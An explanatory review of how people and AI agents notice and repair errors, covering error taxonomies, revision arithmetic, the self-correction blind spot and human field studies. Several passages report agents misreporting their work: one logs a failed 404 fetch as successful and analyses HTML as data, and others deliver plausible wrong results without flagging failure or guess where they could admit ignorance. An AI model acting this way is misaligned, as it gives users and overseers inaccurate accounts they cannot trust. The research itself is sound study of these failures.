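# How people and AI systems notice and recover from errors in open-ended tasks

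## What it takes to notice and repair an error

People make errors constantly and catch many of them before they have consequences. Psychologists have seriously studied how people do this since about 1980. The same question now arises for language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text, and especially for agents, which are language models that use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, see the results and choose the next action. The question matters most in open-ended tasks, where nobody supplies the steps in advance and often nobody has decided what would count as success. The person or agent has no correct answer to check against along the way, so the outcome depends on whether they notice that something has gone wrong and fix it.

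Analysing an unfamiliar dataset is an open-ended task. One exercise in KramaBench, a collection of data-analysis problems for agents, asks for the average of the Kp index, a measure of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field, from three files of 8,760 hourly readings each. The files have no header row, so an analyst or agent who loads them with the usual Python command loses the first reading in each file, because the command treats the first row as column names. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent made this mistake and then joined the files, which inflated the table 260-fold without producing an error message.

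### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Different kinds of error could have produced that table. The psychologist James Reason sorts errors by whether the failure occurs in the plan or in carrying it out, and the field still uses his three terms. A slip is an action that departs from a sound plan. For example, the analyst knows that the files lack a header and means to specify this, but types the wrong option. A lapse is a planned action that somebody forgets, as when the analyst intends to name the columns by hand, takes a phone call and then carries on without doing it. A mistake is an action that follows a wrong plan, such as one based on the analyst's belief that data files always begin with column names.

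Reason's own examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* come from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust a dose for a patient with kidney disease, because they don't know the disease calls for it, has made a mistake.

Many agents write out a plan before they act, so a reader can compare the plan with what the agent did, even though nobody can inspect the agent's intentions. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes one case that is a mistake and another that is closer to a slip. In the first, the agent's plan left out two required data sources, so the analysis covered 9,073 records instead of 11,838. In the second, the plan for comparing sales channels was sound, but the agent used the wrong formula for average unit price. The header error,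 when an agent makes it, is probably a mistake too. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested agents on unfamiliar neuroscience data, reports that they repeatedly adopted a common convention that did not fit the dataset, without checking it against the raw data.

### Detection, identification and recovery

Psychologists divide the handling of an error into three stages: detection, identification and recovery. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) takes this division from Sellen and Norman. Detection is realising that something has gone wrong, with or without knowing what. For example, an analyst notices that a joined table has far too many rows. Identification is working out what the error is, in this case that a row of readings has become the header. Recovery is undoing the error or containing its effects so that the task can still succeed.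 The analyst reloads the files or, if a wrong average has already gone out in a report, issues a correction.

Somebody can complete the first stage and get stuck at the second. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students a made-up dataset of step counts and body mass index for 1,786 people. Plotting one against the other reveals a gorilla. Students with specific hypotheses to test often skipped the plot, and those without had nearly five times the odds of finding the gorilla, though the comparison included only 33 students. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), an informal blog test with one conversation per model, gave the same data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both reported averages as though the people were real. When the blogger uploaded the plot as an image and asked again, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that the patterns looked artificial and that the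 data did not seem to be real measurements, but it never recognised the gorilla. *The data-hypothesis relationship* fairly objects that spotting an irrelevant picture is a poor measure of scientific insight, but any analyst would still want to know that the data are fake.

Noticing an error requires a trigger, which can be internal or external feedback. Internal feedback is a mismatch between what a person did and what they remember meaning to do. External feedback is a sign of error from outside the person or model, such as a failed test or a colleague's objection. In the Kp case, it came from a rule-based monitor that flags any join that multiplies the number of rows by more than five. For a language model, feedback is external if it comes from outside the context, which is the text the model has when it produces its next output, including its own earlier output. An error message from a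 tool adds new information to the context, but an instruction to reread the previous answer does not.

The most direct trigger is a forcing function, a feature of the environment that blocks progress until somebody deals with the error. Blavier and colleagues give the example of a door that will not open because the person has the wrong key. Software can contain forcing functions too. In *Fail Loudly* (2026), Yan, Deng and colleagues built a runtime for data agents that rejects a merge of two tables until the agent states how the rows pair up. Sellen held that internal feedback reveals only slips and that mistakes come to light through external feedback or forcing functions, because a person who correctly carries out a wrong plan feels no mismatch.

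### Halting and plausible errors

When a conventional program reaches a case its author did not foresee, it usually stops with an error message, so the user knows there is no result. A language model in the same position usually produces an answer anyway, and the answer may be a plausible error, meaning a wrong result with no outward sign of being wrong. Conventional programs can also produce plausible errors, because they stop only where an operation is impossible or where somebody wrote a check. The command that read the first row of the Kp files as column names ran without an error message because a row of numbers is a legal set of column names.

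Agents can fail by halting or by finishing with a wrong result. Halting here includes repeating actions until they hit a limit and handing the task back unfinished. *DSAEval* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, records runs in which data loading failed and no later step could start, and others that ended in reports unsupported by any code the agent had run.

*Agent Meltdowns* (2026) describes an agent that continued past a failure that would have stopped a simple script, and produced a plausible but wrong result. The agent, Magentic running on GPT-5, had to analyse a data file at a web address that returned "404", the error code for a missing page. It tried variants of the address and then Google's cached copy, which returned the HTML of a web page. The agent logged that it had successfully fetched the data, then parsed the HTML as a table and reported column types and missing values.

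Yan and colleagues audited DS-STAR, a data-science agent that already had a step for verifying its own plans, on 1,054 tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model. Of the 580 runs that scored zero, 405 delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting a failure. In one case, the agent was asked to set two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged them without a pairing rule and produced a tidy table of 25 rows. On 84 tasks, the agent delivered nothing. With the new runtime and the same underlying model, normal-looking wrong results fell to 289 and non-deliveries to 24, which shows that a system can make fewer errors without halting more often.

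### When checking helps and when it hurts

A second look can repair a wrong answer. It can also spoil a right one. Four quantities determine the result:

final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)·d·r

Here *a* is accuracy at the first attempt, *f* is the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, *d* is the share of errors that the person or model detects, and *r* is the share of detected errors that they then repair. The first term covers right answers that stay right after the check, and the second covers wrong answers that are corrected.

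If a = 0.80 and r = 0.8, then 800 of 1,000 first answers are right and 200 are wrong. With d = 0.5 and f = 0.02, revision spoils 16 of the right answers, detects 100 of the errors and repairs 80 of those. That makes 864 right answers, so accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.864. If detection falls to d = 0.1 and spoiling rises to f = 0.05, revision spoils 40 right answers, detects 20 errors and repairs 16. Accuracy is then 0.776, so it would have been better not to check.

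Checking raises accuracy when (1 − a)·d·r is larger than a·f. At a = 0.80, d·r must exceed four times f, so in the second case detection would have had to exceed 0.25 for checking to help. The condition quickly becomes harder to meet as first attempts improve. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that at a = 0.95, d·r must exceed 19 times f. With f = 0.05 and r = 0.8, even perfect detection would then leave accuracy lower than before.

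In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had open-weight models revise their answers without new evidence. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5% of its right ones. Yet revision raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and lowered the larger model's by 1.1, because the smaller model started at 17% accuracy and had few right answers to lose, while the larger started at 89%.

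Repeated checking increases the difference. If the rates stay constant from round to round, accuracy approaches d·r/(f + d·r) from any starting point. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the equivalent limit for a single question. Accuracy rises towards 0.95 in the first worked case and falls towards 0.62 in the second. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while GPT-3.5's kept rising to 68% by the third.

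Most work on revision, from *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) onwards, treats d·r as a single rate of correction. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, measure detection and repair separately, using a program that checks models' chemical claims against databases. Detection was the bottleneck, with rates from 0.19 to 0.94 across types of claim, compared with 0.80 to 0.97 for repair. But the high repair rates depended on each flag coming with the correct value from the database. When they added a second detector that flagged claims without supplying a value, detection of wrong formation energies rose from 19% to about 94%, but only 46% of the claims it sent back were right after revision, and the error rate did not improve.

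### What each kind of study can measure

No single design provides all four quantities. The table shows what each of the main designs can provide. A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, actions and observations.

| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | *d*, and *r* after detection; *f* if the set includes correct items | *a*, and whether the errors resemble natural ones |
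| Scoring the same answers before and after revision | *a*, *f* and the product *d·r* | *d* and *r* separately |
| Annotated traces | Shares of known errors that the agent visibly recognises and repairs | Errors that the annotators miss; usually *f* |
| Think-aloud and field studies | *d* and *r* for errors that the researcher can establish | Usually *f*; in the field, the total number of errors |
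| Direct comparisons of people and models | Final accuracy of each | Often the separate quantities behind it |
| Case reports | The course of a particular error | All rates |
| People checking AI work | The checker's *d*, and *f* where the checker overrules right answers | *r*, if the study ends at the verdict |

The second row needs paired records of each answer before and after revision. Reitich shows why with a published result in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after revising its own work. The model could have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled seventeen, and the totals would be the same.

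Detection rates from different designs are hard to compare even when the papers use the same term, partly because the denominators differ. The 405 plausible errors in the DS-STAR audit, for example, are 70% of the failed runs, 42% of the delivered results and 38% of all tasks. *LiveClawBench* (2026) counts an error only when a tool's output contains an error keyword. By its own account this ignores errors of meaning, so plausible errors go uncounted. It also counts any changed call or switch of tool as a recovery, whether or not the change worked.

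Studies also differ in what they count as evidence of detection. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,403 errors in agents' traces, marking separately where each error began, where the agent recognised it and where it recovered. Agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%), but in 172 of those recoveries the annotators could find no point of recognition. For instance, an agent might switch back and forth between two product pages and then pick the right product. If only recoveries with visible recognition before the repair are counted, the total falls to 553, or 39% of all errors. The formula doesn't cover the other 172, because it treats detection as the first step.

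The experimenter's choice of errors also matters. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) plants errors in the results that tools return to data agents, by rescaling an average, reversing a sign or swapping two labels. Every model tested therefore faces the same kinds of error, none of its own making. When models make their own errors, the mix varies between them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, against 22% of DeepSeek's, so the two models' correction rates are based on different mixes of errors. Some experiments don't test detection at all. The first two studies in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) intervene at a known point of failure, and only the third requires the software to find and classify the error itself.

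It is not always clear what counts as an error. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argued that calling something a human error is a social and psychological judgement, and that knowing the outcome biases it. Checking against an answer key can also flag correct answers as errors. When Polat and colleagues checked models' figures for band gaps, an electronic property of solids, against a single database of computed values, the check flagged 116 errors, but 107 of these were correct experimental values. A study that used this check to measure how often the models noticed their own errors would have penalised them for leaving correct answers unchanged.

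## Theories of why people and language models notice or miss errors

### Mismatch between intention and result

Psychologists mostly explain error detection as a comparison between what a person intended or expected and what they then perceive. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) wrote that detecting an error requires a discrepancy and a mechanism that monitors behaviour, separate from whatever selects and carries out the action.

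The comparison is difficult because intentions are much more abstract than movements. A driver who intends to go home may be moving the right hand down and the left hand up to turn the wheel. Comparing that movement with the intention to go home doesn't show whether the movement is correct. Norman proposed that people solve this problem by breaking an intention down into finer and finer parts and monitoring each level separately. In speech, for example, one process would check loudness, another the choice of words and another the meaning.

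Errors go unnoticed when monitoring happens at the wrong level. Norman describes a van driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the passenger-side mirror but said "window" instead. For several rounds, the passenger asked what to do and the driver repeated the request. According to Norman, the driver was monitoring whether the word "window" came out properly, which it did.

The theory therefore predicts that people catch slips more easily than mistakes. A person can notice a slip from either the action itself or its result, but can notice a mistake only from the result.

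Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, classified how people detect errors, using a diary study of nearly 600 everyday cases. As Blavier and colleagues summarise it, to notice a bad result a person must have some expectation about the result, be able to see the effects, pay attention to them, and connect the surprise with their own action. In open-ended tasks, people often lack the expectation. For example, an analyst who has never seen an average Kp index has little reason to be surprised by a wrong one.

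Sellen also found a kind of detection that involves no surprise. For example, people who know they tend to write the old year in January look for that error and find it. People can also notice a lapse without a surprising result, because they may remember what they had intended to do, as when someone on the way home from the shop remembers the bread they forgot to buy.

The prediction about slips and mistakes has exceptions. Omissions are harder to detect than other slips. Norman points out that a person who forgets both an action and the intention behind it has little left to notice the error by. Blavier and colleagues also cite a study in which observers caught other people's mistakes more easily than their slips. Mismatch theory can accommodate this result, because an observer doesn't know exactly what the other person meant to do, which makes slips harder to see, but can judge independently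 whether the plan is good.

Norman worked from about 1,000 reported incidents and declined to give percentages because people choose which errors to record. His collection shows that these kinds of detection occur, but it can't show how often they succeed.

### Conflict with what must be true

People notice mistakes through their consequences, but only if they recognise that the consequences are bad. The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson addressed this problem in 1996 with a theory of how people learn a skill without a teacher. According to EduTech Wiki's *Learning theory of performance errors*, Ohlsson rejected the idea that such learners find errors by comparing the outcome with the best one available, because they would have to know the consequences of every choice they could have made.

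Ohlsson proposed instead that people experience an error as a conflict between what they see and what they know must be true. He called the things that must be true constraints. In the Kp files, for example, a full year of hourly readings must have 8,760 rows, because a year of 365 days has 8,760 hours. An analyst who knows this and sees 8,759 rows will realise that something is wrong, even if nobody objects and the analyst doesn't know the right average.

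The theory separates knowing how to act from knowing what must be true, which explains how the same person can make an error and then recognise it. It also traces errors to rules that are too general. One such rule is that the first row contains the column names, which the analyst corrects by limiting it to files whose first row contains labels.

If Ohlsson is right, people need to know the particular subject to detect errors in it, and general carefulness can't replace that knowledge. The junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease calls for a lower dose will feel no conflict however often they reread the prescription. Ohlsson implemented the theory in a computer simulation that learned skills by correcting its own errors. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not what share of their errors people detect this way.

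### Brain activity after an error

The brain responds to some errors too quickly for deliberate checking. When people press one of two keys in response to a simple signal, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage that peaks within about a tenth of a second of a wrong press. Researchers call this the error-related negativity, and at first they thought it was the brain detecting the error.

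The studies that Blavier and colleagues reviewed in 2005 are evidence against that interpretation. The same wave follows some correct responses, and it shrinks when experimenters tell participants to put speed before accuracy. The reviewers conclude that the wave reflects a general check on how the person is carrying out the task. A later positive wave follows only actual errors, so it is more likely to reflect error detection.

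Some corrections begin before the error is complete. In similar tasks, the muscle for the wrong response often contracts, but too weakly to press the key, and the right response follows. Blavier and colleagues report that participants made ten times as many of these incipient errors as full ones.

These results are good evidence that the brain monitors its own actions, but they provide little evidence about complex problems. In a key-press task, the participant knows the right response almost as soon as the signal appears and can compare the action with it. An analyst who has misunderstood a dataset doesn't know the right answer, so they can't make that comparison. The recordings support the part of mismatch theory that deals with slips, but they don't show that the brain produces a signal when someone adopts a wrong hypothesis.

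### Building on earlier output

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given everything in the context:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A model's own errors become part of its context like any other text. If an agent mistakenly writes that each Kp file contains 8,759 readings, that number joins the original task in the context. Text that agrees with the number will then often be more probable than text that contradicts it, because in most documents later sentences agree with earlier ones.

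This explanation predicts that an early error will persist and lead to others, and that a fresh context without the error should help. But the explanation is incomplete, because the context may also contain evidence against the error, and a model could give a high probability to a sentence that corrects it. Whether it does depends on what usually followed errors in the text it learned from.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", in datasets for fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from example responses. In five conventional datasets, the median example contained none of these words, and even at the 95th percentile there was only one. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, the medians were 30 and 170.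 Part of the difference must come from length, and "However" has many other uses. The count also leaves out text from pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage, so it doesn't show how often writers in general correct themselves midway.

Tsui argues that the gap arises because people who write or rate example answers prefer polished ones, so the answers a model learns from rarely include an error followed by its correction. The model should therefore be able to correct an error in a user's message but leave the same error in its own answer. Tsui calls this pattern a self-correction blind spot and found it on average across 14 models.

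Tsui tested the explanation by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 traces from a reasoning model, which shrank the blind spot by 76%. The test problems were mathematical, but over 98% of the traces came from other subjects, so the improvement probably did not come from extra mathematical knowledge. Training on the traces also teaches other habits, such as ruling out the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

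Something inside the model must also distinguish its own errors from a user's. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui recorded the internal state at the end of an error, once with the error in the user's message and once with the same error in the model's answer, and averaged the difference over many problems. Subtracting this average difference while the model processed its own error generally made the model correct the error more often. Subtracting a random change of the same size mostly had little effect. Adding "Wait" after the error also prompted corrections but hardly moved the internal state in the same direction, so at least two mechanisms seem to lead to correction.

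This applies only to errors that a model knows enough to correct. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left in their own answers, and presented them as coming from a user. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the rest because they lacked the knowledge needed to see the conflict, which is the reason Ohlsson gives for people.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

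A model may give a doubtful answer because its training favoured answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance, however small *p* is.

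For example, suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 correctly and would have a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40. If one model responds "I don't know" to those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If the other guesses, it scores 64 on average and ranks higher, despite making an average of 36 errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p*, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a model loses three points for each wrong answer, so the guessing model's expected score falls to 64 − 108 = −44, while the other model still scores 60.

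If the argument is right, models should make plausible errors where they could have admitted ignorance. The same applies to agents if a benchmark gives zero both for a wrong report and for handing the task back. In the DS-STAR audit, normal-looking wrong results far outnumbered non-deliveries, which fits the prediction. But an agent that had no sign its results were wrong could produce the same pattern. Changing the scoring would do little for that agent, because penalties for wrong answers help only if a model's confidence is at least loosely related to its accuracy.

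### Learning to check through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to check its work without any examples of people doing so. It raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. On a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program can award one point for a correct final answer and none otherwise, regardless of how the model reached it.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four are right. In a simple version of the method, training adjusts the probability of each attempt according to its reward minus the average, which here is 0.25. Right attempts get +0.75 and wrong ones get −0.25. Suppose also that the model went back and checked a step in three of the right attempts and three of the wrong ones. The values for attempts with a check add up to 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +1.5, and those for attempts without one add up to 0.75 − 9 × 0.25 = −1.5.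 So training makes checking more probable, and over many problems it can become a habit. Backtracking, which means abandoning a line of work and trying another, can become more common in the same way.

Because the reward depends on final accuracy, it also penalises checks that turn right answers into wrong ones. In the revision formula, this training favours both a higher *d·r* and a lower *f*. Fine-tuning on text full of corrections lacks this safeguard, because a model could learn to write "Wait" without learning when a check is worthwhile.

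The method works only if the model already checks its work occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing for the reward to reinforce. It also requires somebody to score the result, which is often impossible in an open-ended task. Habits learned on checkable problems may carry over to others. Tsui's fine-tuning result gives some evidence of transfer between subjects, though the test problems all had definite answers.

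Once reinforcement learning has produced the habit, ordinary fine-tuning can pass it on to other models. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on about 600,000 reasoning traces that included corrections. In Tsui's tests, two of these models had a blind spot 84% smaller on average than the models Tsui compared them with. The habit also depends on whether a model uses extended reasoning. Each Qwen3 model can answer with or without it using the same network, and the blind spot persisted when the models answered without it.

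### A mathematical account of error propagation

In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) offer a formal explanation of the blind spot. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's internal state and ask whether later steps make it grow or fade. A disturbance multiplied by 1.01 at every step would be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 0.99 would shrink to 37% of its original size.

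A real model's state has thousands of dimensions, so a matrix *J* replaces the single factor at each step. The product of these matrices, *F*, describes the effect of the whole sequence. Its spectral radius *ρ*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, determines whether a disturbance grows or fades when *F* acts on it again and again. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when *ρ* is at least 1. They also claim that a prompt such as "Wait" produces a correction only if its relative effect on the state, *κ*, exceeds a threshold:

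κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

The proof of the threshold derives the opposite inequality, that *κ* must be smaller than this value, and then reverses it without a valid argument. Petrova and Vejsiu also acknowledge that the threshold is vacuous when *ρ* is 1 or more, which is where the blind spot is supposed to occur. Their calculation for "Wait" uses *ρ* = 0.95, but by their first theorem there is no blind spot at that value.

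A more basic problem with the first theorem is that its proof treats a user's error as text in the context but a model's own error as a disturbance to the internal state. The model's own output also enters the context as text. In Tsui's main experiments, both versions of an error were text and differed only in the label showing who had written them. Whether a disturbance grows or decays doesn't explain why that label should matter.

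The reported measurements don't support the theory. Petrova and Vejsiu give an average blind spot of 64.5% across four language models before any intervention, but their separate figures for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 36%. The 64.5% is the same as Tsui's average for 14 models. Petrova and Vejsiu also count a distilled DeepSeek model as a product of reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek made its distilled models by fine-tuning. It is reasonable to ask whether disturbances grow or fade inside a language model, but this paper doesn't establish that the answer explains the blind spot.

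### Do errors have to compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued in talks since 2023 that generating text one token at a time is bound to fail on long outputs. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and later tokens can't bring it back, then an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows.

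The same calculation works for the steps of a task. With 100 steps and a 2% error rate, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Repair changes the result considerably. If the person or model repairs a share *c* of the errors, the chance becomes:

success = (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 34 |
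| Half | 37% | 69 |
| Three quarters | 61% | 138 |

Repairing three quarters of the errors lets a person or model take on tasks about four times as long with the same chance of success, but the chance of success still falls as tasks get longer. To have an even chance of completing a 1,000-step task at the same error rate, the person or model would have to repair about 96.5% of the errors.

These figures assume that errors are independent, that every step has the same error rate and that every unrepaired error is fatal. Probably none of these assumptions is exactly true. If the error rate is zero on half of all tasks and 4% per step on the other half, the average is still 2%, but the overall chance of success over 100 steps is about 51% instead of 13%, because the errors are concentrated in the harder tasks. Many errors are also harmless, such as a misspelt comment in a program. But a wrong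 belief can both cause an error and prevent its repair, as when an analyst checks the Kp files with the same command that misread them. In such cases, *c* may be close to zero for the errors that matter most.

The argument also assumes that errors can't be corrected later. The formula with *c* gives each error one chance of repair and treats any that remain as fatal. In practice, an agent may find and correct an error many steps later. Suppose that at each step, error-free work has a probability *e* of going wrong, and work containing an error has a probability *q* of being corrected. If these probabilities stay constant, the chance that the work is error-free approaches q/(e + q), rather than zero, as the task gets longer. This has the same form as the limit for repeated checking. With e = 0.02, the limit is 83% if q = 0.10 and 33% if q = 0.01.

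## Records of people catching their own errors

How long a task people can complete depends heavily on the share of their errors they repair. To estimate that share, researchers need to know which errors people missed as well as which they caught. Missed errors are easiest to identify when the problems have known answers, so the best figures come from laboratory studies.

### Thinking aloud over statistics and database problems

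In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving* (Allwood and Montgomery, 1982), ten people thought aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Ten others had to stop after each substep and check the previous one. The participants detected 25 of their 56 errors, or 45%, and about half of those were computational errors. According to Blavier and colleagues, nobody had previously run experiments solely to find out how people detect errors.

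In a study of people thinking aloud, participants most often noticed an error because a calculation gave an extreme value. Errors that give plausible values lack this cue. Someone who calculates that the average height of a class is 17 metres will look for the error, but someone who gets 1.6 metres instead of 1.7 probably won't. Participants also discovered some errors spontaneously, and found others because they were unhappy with something about the solution other than the number.

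The instruction to check each substep helped somewhat. It led participants to remove nine errors, and they caught errors by working through a step again only in response to it. But participants tended to check by routine or without going into detail. Allwood and Montgomery attributed this partly to the wording of the instructions and discussed how to improve it.

Thinking aloud may change how people check their work. Putting each step into words makes them go over it once more, so they may catch errors they would have missed in silence. Talking also takes attention, which could make them miss errors they would otherwise have caught. Detection rates from think-aloud studies may therefore be higher or lower than the rates for people working normally.

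*Error Detection Processes in Statistical Problem Solving* (Allwood, 1984) reports a similar study in which 16 people thought aloud. According to the summary in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), participants detected 69% of their errors. They caught 87% of execution errors, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of errors in the method of solution, which correspond to mistakes. Execution errors made up 62% of the total and method errors 21%. If that total covers all the errors made, participants caught only about a quarter of the rest, which were mainly skipped steps and errors in higher-level mathematics.

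Allwood also recorded what people were doing when they noticed an error. Sometimes they suddenly saw, or thought they saw, a specific error. At other times they found a result strange but couldn't say what was wrong. Occasionally they found an error during a routine check, without having suspected one.

Rizzo and colleagues used the same categories in a 1987 study that Alexander also summarises. They had 16 people think aloud while solving problems with a database. In one condition, the complexity of the task varied over four sessions. In the other, participants looked for a different item in the same record each session. The researchers distinguished rule-based mistakes, in which someone applies a familiar rule to a situation it doesn't fit, from knowledge-based mistakes, in which someone has no rule for the situation and reasons wrongly about it.

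| Study | Type of error | Sudden detection | Suspicion | Routine check | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood | Execution | 64% | 22% | 2% | 13% |
| Allwood | Solution method | 23% | 26% | 5% | 48% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | Slips and lapses | 72% | 4% | 7% | 16% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | Rule-based mistakes | 42% | 35% | 9% | 14% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, first condition | Knowledge-based mistakes | 15% | 57% | 10% | 18% |
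| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | Slips and lapses | 82% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | Rule-based mistakes | 82% | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| Rizzo and colleagues, second condition | Knowledge-based mistakes | 29% | 37% | 2% | 32% |

Not every row adds up to 100%, but the pattern is clear enough. Mismatch theory predicts that people catch slips more often than mistakes. Allwood's results fit that prediction, and the results from the second database condition do too, at least for knowledge-based mistakes. In the first database condition, people missed all three types of error at about the same rate. How much more often people catch slips seems to depend on the task.

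People usually notice a slip, such as a typing error, suddenly and know at once what it is. A knowledge-based mistake more often begins as a suspicion that something is wrong, and the person still has to work out what. Open-ended tasks have few ready-made rules, so they probably produce many knowledge-based mistakes.

Participants in the database study detected 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, or 86%, compared with 45% and 69% in the statistics studies. One likely reason is that a database responds to every command, which gives people feedback they don't get from a half-finished calculation on paper. Participants also improved with practice, as they learned to use the feedback and to specify their intentions more exactly.

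### Diaries of everyday errors

Psychologists have also asked people to write down the errors they make in daily life. The best-known collection is Sellen's, in *Detection of Everyday Errors*. A 1990 account by Sellen probably describes the same diaries. According to Alexander, 75 people in that account reported their errors through the day and how they had noticed each one.

People noticed 40% of the errors from the result of an action, again the most common cue, and 11% from something wrong with the action itself. Another person pointed out 16%, and people discovered 8% when something physically stopped them from continuing. The remaining 26% were lapses, which Sellen set aside because people detect them by remembering. Something in the surroundings reminds them, they notice that a goal is unfinished, or they go back over what they had meant to do.

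When people caught an error by noticing that the action itself was wrong, it was mostly during habits that need little thought. Noticing an error during the action doesn't always prevent it. Sellen and Norman (1992), in *The Psychology of Slips*, quote somebody who meant only to lock the door, but then put the chain on too while thinking that this wasn't what they wanted to do.

Like Norman's collection of slips, the diaries leave out errors that nobody caught, so they can't show how often people notice their errors. Sellen's figures therefore don't mean that people catch 84% of their everyday errors without help. In *A diary study of action slips in healthy individuals*, 189 volunteers recorded an average of 6.4 slips in a week, which could mean that they made few slips or that they made many and noticed few.

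### Medication errors that nurses didn't notice

An observer can record errors that the person making them doesn't notice. Alexander describes a 1962 study by Barker of nurses giving medication in a hospital. An observer working with the researcher watched nine nurses and recorded 93 errors. The nurses noticed none of them, including one nurse who made eight. Barker estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, yet staff filed only 36 reports.

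Of the errors, 37% were doses that the nurse hadn't given by the time the next one was due, 21% were doses that were too large or too small, and 18% were drugs that nobody had ordered for that patient.

The nurses had little chance of noticing these errors. They worked from medication cards and updated the patient's record from the same cards, so any error on a card also went into the record. Nobody compared the treatment with the doctor's original order again. If a patient then got worse, staff could attribute it to the illness or to a reaction to the drug. In Sellen's terms, the effects were visible but nobody connected them with the action.

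Still, the finding doesn't mean that nurses catch none of their errors, because the observer counted an error only when a nurse gave a dose wrongly or missed it. If a nurse picked up the wrong bottle and put it back, the error wouldn't appear in the count. An observer also can't see an error that someone makes and corrects in their head. Some nurses may have known about a few of the 93 errors without regarding them as errors. Barker counted any drug given more than half an hour early or late, which a busy nurse could easily have considered acceptable.

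### Who notices errors on the flight deck

Airline crews work with more safeguards than Barker's nurses did. Two pilots share the flight deck, instruments show the results of their actions, and air traffic controllers follow the aircraft from the ground. For her master's thesis, Alexander studied how these safeguards work, using reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential database that NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration set up in 1975. Of the 1,091 reports on passenger flights that she read, 245 described a pilot's error in enough detail to show how somebody had noticed it.

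Of the errors for which Alexander could tell who had noticed, air traffic controllers caught 53%, the pilot who made the error 24%, the other pilot 19%, and other ground staff about 4%. Pilots didn't catch their own slips significantly more often than their lapses or mistakes, which is surprising given the laboratory results.

The 24% rate of self-detection probably reflects which errors pilots report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, so pilots have most to gain from reporting errors that a controller has already seen. In one report, a captain cleared to descend to 8,000 feet meant to enter 8,000 but entered 3,000. If he had noticed and corrected it at once, he would have had nothing to report. Only 20% of the errors in the sample were slips, against 41% lapses and 39% mistakes, which Alexander attributes to pilots correcting most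 slips before they matter. The 24% therefore can't serve as a general rate.

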